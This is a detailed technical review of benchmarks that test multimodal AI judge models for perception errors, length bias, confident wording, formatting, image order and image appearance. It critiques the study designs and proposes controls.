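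The researchers then calculated how often GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and models from the Qwen2-VL and Molmo families chose wrongly in each category. They report error rates above 67% for existence and recognition, and an average of 41.8% for reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B on 80.9% of recognition pairs. They conclude that weak perception limits judges more than weak reasoning does.

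The way the pairs were selected undermines this comparison. Only the general and hallucination pairs went through the filter described earlier, which kept pairs that Qwen2-VL-7B and three other small models had all misjudged. Judges consistently did better on randomly sampled pairs, so the high error rates for existence and recognition partly reflect the filter.

The strongest judges don't show the same pattern even on the filtered pairs. Going by the published accuracies, GPT-4o was wrong on about 36% of the general and hallucination pairs combined and 29.5% of the reasoning pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not part of the error analysis, did slightly worse on the reasoning pairs (35.8% wrong) than on the other two groups combined (about 32%).

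The effect of model size fits the perception explanation better. Counting errors fell from 74.1% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL to 55.9% with the 72-billion-parameter version, whereas larger models reduced reasoning errors by only 6 points on average. Larger models may well count better, but they may also weigh evidence differently when judging, and the counting figures come from only 60 pairs.

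A more basic problem is that the labels describe what is wrong with an answer, not why the judge preferred it. An invented inscription on a park bench counts as a recognition error whether the judge misread the bench or overlooked what it had read. Poor vision alone also can't easily produce error rates well above 50%, because a judge that saw nothing and had no preference about the text would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o-mini took no part in the filtering, so its 67.9% error rate suggests that something drew it towards the false answers, perhaps a preference for their wording or detail, or an expectation that certain objects belong in a scene, such as a sink in a kitchen.

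Combining the error labels with direct questions about the image would be more informative. If a judge chose the wrong answer in most existence pairs but could correctly say whether the object was there, better vision would fix few of those errors. If it also got the direct questions wrong, perception would be the more likely cause.

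## Setting a short correct answer against a long wrong one

A judge that picks a long wrong answer over a short correct one may favour length, or it may have missed the mistake. The reverse pair, a long correct answer against a short wrong one, helps tell these apart. A judge that favours length will do well on the reverse pair, while a judge that is poor at finding mistakes will do badly on both.

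*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, March 2026) introduces M-JudgeBench, a benchmark of 3,712 pairs that includes both kinds. Of these pairs, 1,610 test for length bias, 1,364 compare answers of similar length, and 738 test whether a judge notices an error in the reasoning when the final answer is correct.

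### The pairs in M-JudgeBench

The questions come from seven existing sets of exam, mathematics and reasoning problems with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V answered them at temperatures from 0.01 to 2, which produced both right and wrong answers to many questions. GPT-4.1 then extracted the final answer from each response for comparison with the official one.

Each response contains a chain of thought, meaning reasoning written out step by step before the final answer. The short ones are ordinary explanations. The long ones include the explicit thinking that some models produce before they answer, and only Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V wrote these. The benchmark combines the responses into three length conditions (the pair counts follow from the published percentages):

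| Condition | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-correct | Short reasoning, correct result | Long reasoning, wrong result | 325 |
| Long-correct | Long reasoning, correct result | Short reasoning, wrong result | 325 |
| Bare answer | Correct result only, such as "Final Answer: X" | Chain of thought, wrong result | 960 |

In the first two conditions, "correct" refers only to the final result. Unlike Multimodal RewardBench, M-JudgeBench does not have experts check the reasoning in these pairs, so some chosen answers may reach the correct result through faulty reasoning. A judge that rejects such an answer for its reasoning loses a point.

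### Reading the two accuracies together

The short-correct and long-correct conditions have the same number of pairs, so a judge that always picks the longer answer scores 50% on the two combined. The mean of the two accuracies therefore indicates how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The difference between them, which Zou and colleagues also use to measure length bias, indicates length preference. In this table, accuracies are percentages, and a positive difference means the judge favours long answers.

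| Judge | Short-correct | Long-correct | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5 | 79.4 | 56.5 | +45.8 |
| GPT-5-chat | 42.2 | 76.9 | 59.5 | +34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2 | 74.5 | 67.8 | +13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 52.6 | 56.6 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9 | 40.3 | 58.6 | −36.6 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have almost the same mean accuracy, but GPT-4.1 picks the long answer in 73% of pairs and GPT-4o in 46%. Qwen3-VL-4B picks it in only 32%. Either column of accuracies would be misleading by itself. Qwen3-VL-4B looks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the short-correct pairs, and GPT-4.1 looks better than both on the long-correct pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest mean by about eight points.

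The preference for long or short answers varies by model. Chen, Yao and colleagues report results for 20 judges, counting a model's thinking and non-thinking modes separately. Twelve did better on the long-correct pairs and eight on the short-correct ones. The text-only reward models in *One Bias After Another* also differed in which length they favored when the researchers varied length and correctness independently.

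Qwen3-VL-4B's scores in the three conditions imply an accuracy of 25.8% over all 1,610 length pairs, but the paper elsewhere gives 31.5%, so at least one number is wrong. InternVL3.5-4B, another small open model, has consistent figures and also favours short answers. Its accuracy is 61.9% when the short answer is correct and 40.9% when the long one is.

As with the earlier splits by length, one group of pairs may be harder than the other. Unequal difficulty would tend to push all judges in the same direction, so it can't easily explain why GPT-4.1 does so badly on the pairs that Qwen3-VL-4B handles best. But it does mean that an unbiased judge's difference might not be zero. If it were +10 because the short-correct pairs are harder, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be nearly neutral and GPT-4o would favour short answers by 18 points. A shift of that size would not reverse the preferences of GPT-4.1 or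 Qwen3-VL-4B.

The two answers also differ in more than length. Explicit thinking reads differently from a finished explanation, and a judge might like or dislike it for that reason. The models that wrote the answers differ too. Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V wrote all the long answers, and as judges they favour long answers by 20 and 18 points, so part of that preference may be for their own style. This explanation doesn't work for GPT-4.1, which wrote some of the short answers and none of the long ones.

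A judge's preference can also change from one benchmark to another. Zou and colleagues measured a length bias of +32.9 points for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, whereas its bias on M-JudgeBench is −8.0. The two tests use different questions, answers and prompts. Zou and colleagues' prompt asked for depth and detail, but the M-JudgeBench prompt prioritizes the correct final answer and includes the instruction "Do not prefer longer reasoning by default." Neither number therefore measures GPT-4o's length bias in general.

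### Accuracy on pairs of similar length

Each of the 1,364 pairs of similar length sets short reasoning against short or long against long. The two answers come from the same author in some pairs and from different authors in others. Most judges score between 50% and 70% on these pairs, so they have trouble picking the correct answer even without a large gap in length.

GPT-4.1 averages 57.7% on them, only about a point above its mean of 56.5% in the crossed conditions. GPT-4o averages 58.6%, two points above its crossed-condition mean, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 75.4%, nearly eight points above its own.

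The simple model from the first section gives a similar answer for GPT-4.1. Its accuracies of 79.4% and 33.5% imply a quality margin d of 0.20 and a length bonus b of 0.62. With the bonus set to zero, its accuracy would be Φ(0.20), or about 58%, close to its score on pairs of similar length. Removing the bias would greatly change which answers GPT-4.1 prefers, but the judge would still be wrong in more than 40% of pairs.

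Some of the similar-length pairs may be easier because different models wrote the two answers. When both answers are short, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 80.8% if different models wrote them and 57.7% if the same model did. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 87.2% and 73.6%. Judges may be recognising the stronger model's style without finding the error. In the published example of a different-model pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct answer and GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong one. If that is typical, Gemini could raise its score as a judge by favouring its own answers.

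Same-model pairs, like those in Multimodal RewardBench, remove this cue, and their correct and incorrect answers can also be about the same length on average. In the 350 same-model pairs of *JudgeBench* (2024), a text-only benchmark, correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561.

### A bare correct answer against wrong reasoning

For the third condition, Chen, Yao and colleagues used questions for which no response model had produced a correct chain of thought. They wrote the correct answer in one line and paired it with a wrong chain of thought from a strong model. The table compares percentage accuracy on these pairs with the average on the pairs of similar-length responses.

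| Judge | Bare answer | Similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5-think | 20.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.3 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 35.5 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.4 | 47.4 |

All the other judges score below 10% on the bare answers. LLaVA-v1.6 scores best, though it is an old 7-billion-parameter model that does no better than guessing on the pairs of similar length. It probably scores higher here because its verdicts are more random, so a high score in this condition doesn't indicate a good judge.

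These 960 pairs make up 26% of the benchmark, so they also have a large effect on the overall results. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy is 50.4%, about what guessing would produce, but it would be 66.4% without the bare-answer pairs. LLaVA-v1.6 would rise only from 45.7% to 49.2%, so the gap between the two judges would grow from about 5 points to 17.

Chen, Yao and colleagues interpret the result as a "structural and context-dependent length bias", but length alone can't explain it, because Qwen3-VL-4B picks the bare answer in only 3.5% of pairs yet favours short reasoning over long reasoning by a wide margin.

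The short answer's lack of reasoning may influence the judge more than its length does. A judge that can't solve the problem has no way to check "Final Answer: X", but it can look for mistakes in a chain of thought. If it finds none, choosing the worked answer is sensible, because strong models are often right and the bare answer comes with no evidence.

The judging prompt reinforces this. It makes the correct final answer the priority, but its criteria also include sound reasoning, accurate interpretation of the image, and not omitting essential reasoning. When a judge can't decide which result is correct, these other criteria all favour the worked answer.

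The study gave its three specialised judges, which other researchers had trained to compare answers, their usual prompts plus an instruction to choose the most accurate answer first and then consider the reasoning. They still scored only 4% to 6%. The low scores are therefore less likely to be due only to unclear priorities, but the instruction can't help a judge that rates the wrong answer as accurate.

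*MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in vision-language models, used Qwen3-VL-235B to mark answers and found it more lenient towards answers of one to three words. In 11 of the 29 cases where the judge accepted an answer that people had rejected, the answer was a short factual one that was only partly right. Marking one answer is a different task from choosing between two, and this model is much larger than the Qwen judges in M-JudgeBench, but the result is a further reason not to assume that judges reject answers simply for being short.

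### When the judge makes the same mistake

The choice of questions creates another problem for the length-bias explanation. Several strong models had already failed every question in the bare-answer condition, so a judge may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the wrong chain of thought and choose that answer because it matches the judge's own.

There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 text-only multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also graded other models against a judge model's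 answers, which counted wrong answers as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

The problem is even more direct for the four models that wrote the responses in M-JudgeBench, because they also serve as judges. GPT-4.1, for instance, had failed to solve these questions before judging them. To choose correctly, it would have to recognise a right answer that it had not reached itself and that came with no reasoning.

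A rough calculation shows that shared mistakes alone could produce scores close to those of GPT-5-think and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose a judge works out its own answer to each question, always gets it wrong, and matches the rejected response in 60% of pairs. It chooses the rejected response in those pairs and picks at random in the other 40%, where its answer matches neither response. This judge would score 20% without any preference for length or for worked answers.

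GPT-4.1's 4.4% is harder to explain this way. With no preference for worked answers, it would have to share the rejected answer's mistake in 91% of pairs. If it shared the mistake in 60%, it would have to choose the worked answer in 89% of the rest. The 60% comes from text questions with four options, so the rate on these problems could be quite different. Still, GPT-4.1 probably has some preference for worked answers in addition to any shared mistakes.

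Qwen2.5-VL-7B provides better evidence of such a preference. It is near chance on the pairs of similar length and not much better at detecting errors that the researchers inserted into correct reasoning, so it seems to have little ability to judge correctness. If it also had no preference about format, it should choose the bare answer about half the time, but it did so in only 4.4% of pairs. Shared mistakes are a less likely explanation for a weak judge, because Kim and colleagues found fewer of them among less accurate models.

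The near-unanimous failure of the judges is weaker evidence than 20 independent failures would be. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges. If the judges in M-JudgeBench make similar mistakes on the same difficult questions, adding more judges does little to show that length is the cause.

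Like the small-model filter in VL-RewardBench, this selection may have collected questions with wrong official answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 text questions that all 37 models had answered incorrectly, and found that models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. If 2% of the 3,276 source questions in M-JudgeBench had wrong official answers, and each of these questions supplied one bare-answer pair, about 7% of those pairs would be mislabelled. That would not explain a score of 4.4%, but it could affect comparisons between judges whose scores differ by a few points.

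The 738 pairs with inserted errors, by contrast, use relatively easy questions that several models had consistently answered correctly. GPT-4.1 chose the version without the error in 97% of pairs with a logical mistake and 94% of pairs with a false statement about the image. Judges may therefore be much better at checking reasoning when they can solve the problem themselves. The inserted errors could also be easier to notice for other reasons. In one published example, the faulty version sounds less certain because it adds several awkward qualifications to a simple description of a mitochondrion.

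### The missing controls

M-JudgeBench would need two more tests to separate shared mistakes from a preference for worked answers. The first would reverse the formats by pairing a bare wrong answer with a correct worked one. It should use the same difficult questions, so a person would have to write or check the correct reasoning. The second would pair two bare answers, one correct and one wrong.

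The table shows the expected choices of two judges, one that makes the common mistake but has no format preference, and one that can't solve the question but favours worked answers.

| Pair | Judge that shares the mistake | Judge that favours worked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare correct answer against wrong reasoning | Chooses the wrong reasoning | Chooses the wrong reasoning |
| Bare wrong answer against correct reasoning | Chooses the bare wrong answer | Chooses the correct reasoning |
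| Bare correct answer against bare wrong answer | Chooses the wrong answer | Chooses each about half the time |

M-JudgeBench includes only the first row, where the two judges behave alike. The second row could also give a mixed result if the correct reasoning persuades the judge that its own answer was wrong. The third row has no reasoning that could persuade it, so a score well below 50% there would clearly indicate shared mistakes.

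The second test is to ask each judge to answer the questions itself, several times and without seeing either response. The researcher can then divide the pairs into three groups:

- The judge's own answer is correct. If it still chooses the wrong reasoning, it has rejected a result that it could reach by itself.
- The judge's own answer is the same as the rejected one. Choosing the wrong reasoning then says little about length or format, since the judge agrees with the result.
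- The judge's own answer matches neither response. Its choices in this group give a better estimate of how strongly it favours worked answers.

Repeating the questions shows how reliably the judge can answer them itself. Choosing the wrong chain of thought would be strong evidence of a bias if the judge answered correctly every time, but weaker evidence if it was right once in five attempts, because there would then be some reason for it to rely on the reasoning it was shown instead of its own answer.

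Neither test separates the presence of reasoning from its length. To do that, a test would need to compare the same bare correct answer with a short and a long version of the same wrong argument. If the judge rejects the bare answer equally often in both cases, it is responding to the presence of an explanation, not its length. If it rejects the bare answer more often when the argument is longer, length has its own effect.

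### Evidence from newer judges

The newest judges in these results date from 2025. Most of the general-purpose models also had to give a verdict without writing any reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that two Qwen3-VL judges were 2.2 and 4 points less accurate on a different benchmark when they left out the written reasoning. That loss is small compared with the failures on bare answers, but large enough to matter on the pairs of similar length.

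The similarly named MM-JudgeBench is a separate benchmark that includes translations of VL-RewardBench into 24 languages. GPT-5 scored 81.7% on the English version, compared with 56.6% overall for GPT-5-think on M-JudgeBench. Judges can therefore look much weaker on M-JudgeBench than on other benchmarks, partly because of its bare-answer pairs.

Laskar and colleagues define length bias as choosing a longer but incorrect answer. A crossed design also tests the reverse error, choosing a shorter but incorrect answer. In M-JudgeBench, GPT-4o chooses the longer wrong answer in 39% of pairs where the correct answer is short, and the shorter wrong answer in 47% of pairs where the correct answer is long. GPT-4o therefore shows no preference for longer answers on these pairs, although the 39% figure alone would suggest one.

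*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests 26 judges, including more recent models, for nine kinds of bias, but not for length bias. Its most relevant test removes the question and replaces the image with a black one, leaving only the response. A careful judge should then lower its score, because it has nothing to check the response against. On average, Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 99% of the maximum possible amount, and Claude Opus 4.5, in thinking mode, by 92%. GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 20%, so at least one recent judge still gives high scores to answers it cannot check.

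*Reliability without Validity* tested text-only judges, including models released in 2026, on JudgeBench, where length is a weak clue to which answer is correct. Agreement with the correct labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models thus seem much better at telling right answers from wrong ones in text. Most M-JudgeBench judges were weak at telling right from wrong, even when the two answers were similar in length. A judge that improves at this should accept fewer long wrong answers, even if its preference for length stays the same.

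## Testing confident wording, formatting and the look of images

Researchers have tested multimodal judges for length bias many times, but have paid much less attention to confident wording, formatting and the look of images. Zou and colleagues list authority bias and beauty bias among the biases that earlier work found in language-model judges, and add that bias in multimodal judges remains underexplored. MM-JudgeBias, by Lee and colleagues, covers nine types of bias, but neither confidence nor formatting is among them. Lee and colleagues also tested five judges for answer-order, verbosity and self-preference biases, which were already known from text judges. Some of the five strongly favoured a wordier version of an answer with the same meaning.

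The type of evidence also differs for each feature. Researchers have altered the look of images and recorded how judges' scores change. They have studied formatting by analysing votes on answers about images, but those votes came from people rather than AI judges. The nearest multimodal result on confidence comes from questions where the right reply is to admit not knowing, so any conclusion about confident wording is an inference.

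### Confident wording

Multimodal RewardBench takes 508 pairs from PAIRS, a collection of parallel images that Fraser and Kiritchenko built to examine gender and racial bias. Some of these pairs use the rich-or-poor questions described in the first section, for which the right answer is "unclear". The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Yasunaga and colleagues report for each judge on these pairs and on 1,200 pairs of short answers to ordinary visual questions.

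| Judge | PAIRS | Ordinary short questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.5 | 87.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 52.0 | 77.1 |
| Aria | 46.1 | 64.2 |
| Molmo-7B | 34.8 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 20.9 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.1 | 51.8 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B does little better than guessing on the ordinary questions. If it also guessed on PAIRS, it would score 50%, give or take two points. Its actual score falls outside that range, so it must be biased towards the definite reply. The same goes for Llama-3.2-11B.

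The cause could be a preference for definite answers or a social stereotype. The wording of the question may also matter. It offers two options and "unclear" is neither, so a judge may mark the reply down for not answering.

If a judge picks the definite reply whenever it fits a stereotype and "unclear" whenever it doesn't, its accuracy is 1 − p, where p is the share of rejected replies that fit the stereotype. Stereotypes alone could therefore explain Llama-3.2-11B's 20.9% accuracy only if p were 79%. If p were 50%, stereotypes would lower accuracy only to 50%, and the rest of the drop would need another cause. Yasunaga and colleagues give one figure for all 508 pairs, so p is unknown. A score near 50% doesn't prove neutrality, since Llama-3.2-90B could reach 52% by guessing or by following a stereotype that fits 48% of the rejected replies.

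To help separate these causes, the researcher could show each picture twice, once with "rich" as the rejected reply and once with "poor". A judge that favours definite answers would reject "unclear" both times, while a judge that follows a stereotype would reject it only once. The researcher could also ask about things that have no social meaning and that the picture doesn't show, such as whether a closed box is empty. Gemini 1.5 Pro does better on PAIRS than on ordinary questions, and it may have learned to avoid judgements about people without becoming more cautious about other things a picture doesn't show. Some questions should have a visible answer, so that "unclear" is wrong.

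Tests on text judges vary confidence more directly. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) starts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model rewrites 500 answer pairs so that the wrong answer uses phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and the correct one uses phrases such as "It is possible that". Another 500 pairs have invented citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon added to the wrong answers.

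The confidence test changes both answers, so a drop in accuracy would combine a reward for assertiveness with a penalty for hedging. Rewriting one answer at a time would separate the two. Hedging also changes what an answer claims. "It is possible that the bridge opened in 1932" is a weaker statement than "The bridge opened in 1932", so preferring the plain version is somewhat justified when the judge can confirm the date.

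*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) comes closer to varying one attribute at a time. It starts with one answer to a multiple-choice question and makes two variants for each of seven biases, such as authority, verbosity and sentiment. Every variant gives the same answer, that the correct option is a forest. Human raters saw no measurable difference in quality, so the study treats any change in the judge's score as bias. This works well for tone, but an invented citation adds a false claim, and a judge that recognised it should lower the score.

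There seems to be no published test of vision-language judges that varies only hedging, assertiveness or false citations. Such a test could take a caption that a person has checked against the image and compare plain, hedged and assertive versions, such as "The dog is brown", "The dog appears to be brown" and "The dog is unmistakably brown". The details would have to be clearly visible, since "appears to be" is the more accurate wording for a dog half in shadow. To mimic a false citation, a caption could refer to invented visual evidence, like the inscription in the park-name example.

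*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) pairs a correct response with a version whose visual claims contradict the image. The judge's answers to direct questions about the image show that it sometimes misreads the image, and sometimes reads it correctly but still sides with the plausible-sounding response. The two responses differ in their facts, not in how confidently they state them, so the study doesn't test whether a confident tone causes the error.

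### Formatting in votes on answers

Headings, lists and bold text often come with longer answers, and stronger models may use more of all of them. One way to separate these influences is to estimate them together from many votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) does this for Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The method extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength β and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. With style terms added, the probability that answer A wins is

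P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The four z values describe how the answers differ in length, headers, lists and bold text, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give to that difference. For length, z starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and LMSYS then normalises this ratio. Dividing by the sum means that a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

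As an example, suppose that answer A has 300 tokens and six list items, and answer B has 200 tokens and two list items. The ratios are 0.2 for length and 0.5 for lists. LMSYS doesn't define its normalisation, so assume that it divides each ratio by its standard deviation over all pairs, and that these are 0.25 and 0.5. The z values are then 0.8 and 1. LMSYS estimated weights of 0.249 for length and 0.031 for lists, which gives a style advantage of

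0.249 × 0.8 + 0.031 × 1 = 0.23

If the two models are equally strong, A wins with probability σ(0.23), or 56%. If A's model instead wins 60% of its votes against B's, always with this style advantage, the estimated difference in strength would be ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 without style terms. With them it would be 0.18, because the regression assigns the remaining 0.23 to style, nearly all of it to length.

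Votes on these two models alone couldn't separate model strength from a bonus for length. If A's answers are always longer by the same proportion, both explanations predict the same results. The regression needs comparisons in which length varies while the models stay the same, and many other models to compare these two with.

Including length also changes the apparent effect of formatting. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. With all four terms in the model, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. A later analysis of text conversations, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds tone and emoji. When it controlled for these as well, models with an emotional style, such as Grok-3, moved down and Claude 3.7 moved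 up. Its tone scale runs from very negative to very positive and does not measure confidence.

Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, fitted the same kind of regression to users' votes on 30,000 comparisons between 17 models in conversations about images. They added the number of named entities (people, places and other names) as a measure of how specific an answer is. The table shows some of their weights beside those of LMSYS.

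| Feature | Text chats | Image chats | Captioning | Entity recognition | Homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Lists | 0.031 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Named entities | n/a | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The text and image columns come from regressions with different sets of terms, so small differences between them mean little. Length matters most overall. Between equally strong models, one unit of normalised length difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57% across all image chats and to 61% in captioning. Most of the markdown weights are close to zero, and Chou and colleagues report them without margins of error.

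Users called both answers bad in only 11% of captioning comparisons, compared with 31% for homework questions. Chou and colleagues suspect that most captions are good enough that users choose between them by style, as the simple model from the first section would predict.

The weight for named entities is closer to a measure of informativeness than of style. It is largest in entity recognition, where users want names and a more specific answer may well be better. But a wrong name, such as an invented name for a park, would raise the count as much as a correct one.

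None of these weights measures only bias. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The weight for length would then include some of the effect of better quality.

More importantly, the weights describe human voters, and no one seems to have published a similar regression for a multimodal judge's verdicts. The data for one exist in VisionArena-Bench, also built by Chou and colleagues, in which GPT-4o compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, in both orders. Its ranking of 16 models has a rank correlation of 0.97 with Chatbot Arena's vision leaderboard. This agreement is not evidence against a style bias, since the judge may share the voters' preference for long captions. *WildVision* (2024) collected votes on a similar site, where users chat about uploaded images,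 and its data could also be used for such a regression if a judge compared the same answers.

A judge's length weight should be compared with people's relative to the spread of model strengths in each set of verdicts. If the judge's verdicts are less noisy than human votes, all its coefficients will be larger, including the differences in strength between models. A length weight of 0.5 for the judge and 0.25 for people would therefore not mean that the judge has a stronger length bias if its model strengths were also twice as far apart.

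A controlled test would avoid much of this by adding or removing markdown without changing the words. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* includes a formatting test for text judges, again with 500 pairs, in which wrong solutions to school maths problems receive equations, step headers and labels while the correct ones are plain text. Both answers again differ from the originals. There seems to be no test for multimodal judges that changes only the markdown.

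### Comparing images made from a prompt

With generated images the question changes, because the judge compares pictures and answer length plays no part. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-BENCH*, collected triples of a text prompt, a better image and a worse one. They cover four perspectives:

- Alignment asks which image follows the prompt, in its objects, their attributes and number, their positions and what they are doing.
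- Safety sets harmless images against violent, shocking, disgusting or sexual ones.
- Quality sets normal images against blurred ones or ones with distorted faces, limbs or objects.
- Bias asks how likely the person in a picture is to have a given occupation or field of study, and checks whether the score changes with age, race, gender and, for occupations, nationality and religion.

The bias scores therefore concern demographic groups, not length or style. They also reward a judge for giving equal scores, whatever the reason. One of the three measures counts a pair as accurate if the two scores differ by less than a threshold, so a judge that gave every image a 5 would score 100%. LLaVA-1.5-7B is best on this measure, at 83.7%, but it gives tied scores in more than half of the alignment pairs and about three-quarters of the quality pairs.

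The results on alignment and quality are more informative about appearance. Chen, Du and colleagues tested small score models, which output a number for an image and its prompt, and vision-language models. Some of the vision-language models see one image at a time, and others see both together. The averages below are percentages calculated from the results for individual judges, with ties counted as errors.

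| Type of judge | Number tested | Alignment | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models, both images | 4 | 63 | 64 |
| Open models, both images | 3 | 47 | 45 |
| Score models | 6 | 41 | 54 |
| Open models, one image at a time | 8 | 22 | 27 |

Score models outperform both groups of open models on quality, but on alignment they do worse than the open models that see both images. Chen, Du and colleagues attribute the strength of score models to more extensive training on images with text. Another reason may be that developers trained some of them, including PickScore and HPS-v2.1, on human preferences between images, which partly reflect visual appeal.

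The averages hide large differences. Among the commercial models, GPT-4o got 97.6% of the quality pairs right and Claude 3 Opus only 11.9%. With ties removed, Claude's accuracy rises to 70.4%, so it called a tie in roughly five out of six pairs and seldom preferred the damaged image. The published figures also contain some errors. For example, Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy on alignment falls from 52.1% to 31.6% when ties are removed, which is impossible since ties count as mistakes.

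Aesthetics, a score model for visual appeal, shows why quality and alignment need separate scores. With ties removed, it is right on 92.5% of the quality pairs, so it can detect damaged pictures. It is right on only 52.7% of the alignment pairs, which is little better than chance at judging whether a picture follows the prompt.

In MJ-Bench's quality pairs, the better image is always the undamaged one, so a preference for good-looking images still gives the right answer in all of them. To test whether appearance misleads a judge, a benchmark would need some pairs where an attractive image ignores part of the prompt and a plain one follows it, and others where the attractive image follows the prompt and the plain one ignores part of it. M-JudgeBench uses this crossed design for length, but MJ-Bench has no such pairs for appearance.

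Swapping the order of the images changed accuracy by more than most of the differences between judges. Chen, Du and colleagues showed three open models the same pairs of images, once with the better image first and once with it second. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Alignment, better image first | Alignment, worse image first | Quality, better image first | Quality, worse image first |
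|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 75.8 | 34.8 | 91.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 31.1 | 73.0 | 5.7 | 41.5 |
| Idefics2-8B | 32.6 | 32.6 | 49.0 | 43.2 |

InternVL tends to pick the first image and Qwen the second. InternVL's 66.3% on quality in the main results is the average of 91.8% with one image order and 40.7% with the other, so testing only one order would have made it look excellent or poor. The experiment didn't include the commercial models.

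The rating scale also matters, but the alignment results only partly support Chen, Du and colleagues' conclusion that judges give more accurate feedback in words than in numbers. The 15 judges average 35.6% with five verbal grades, from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding", and 37.6% with numbers from 0 to 10. The 11 open models score almost the same on both scales (28.2% and 28.4%), while the four commercial models score seven points lower with words. The open models do score higher with words than with numbers from 0 to 5, where they average 22.7%.

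Ties may explain part of this, since every tie counts as an error and two images are more likely to tie on five grades than on eleven numbers. InternVL's accuracy also varies implausibly, from 27.6% on the 0-to-5 scale to 75.8% on the 0-to-10 scale. The higher figure is identical to its accuracy with the better image first, so image order may have affected the comparison of scales.

### Changing the look of an image

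Altering a picture without changing what it depicts tests the effect of appearance more directly. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 500 images of people, animals, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. They deliberately made many of the images differ from their prompts, for example by showing four flamingos when the prompt specified three. Eight judges scored how well each image matched its prompt, before and after the researchers altered it.

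Some alterations only affect appearance: higher brightness, gamma correction (which changes contrast and mid-tones), black borders and, for pictures of people, a beauty filter. Others add something to the picture, such as boxes around objects, the words "Reference Image", a keyword from the prompt, or the whole prompt.

Hwang and colleagues give detailed results for five judges in five kinds of scene, or 25 combinations. Higher brightness raised the average score in 22 of them, and gamma correction and black borders each raised it in 23. The increases are mostly small, such as the rise from 1.65 to 1.72 in GPT-4.1's average for pictures of people with higher brightness. Each average covers 100 images, so if the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.05 and a rise of 0.07 could be chance. The consistent direction is better evidence than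 any single result, although the judges all saw the same images, so their results are not fully independent.

The judges may prefer brighter pictures, but the averages could also have risen because gamma correction made the scores more erratic. Several averages are below 1, so the scale must reach down to zero and many images must have scored near the bottom, where scores have more room to rise than to fall. The results for outdoor scenes, which all five judges scored highest, fit this explanation. Gamma correction changed four of the five averages there by 0.03 points or less, while it raised the averages for animals by 0.05 to 0.11. Repeating the test on images that match their prompts almost perfectly would show which explanation is right, because random changes would then lower the average.

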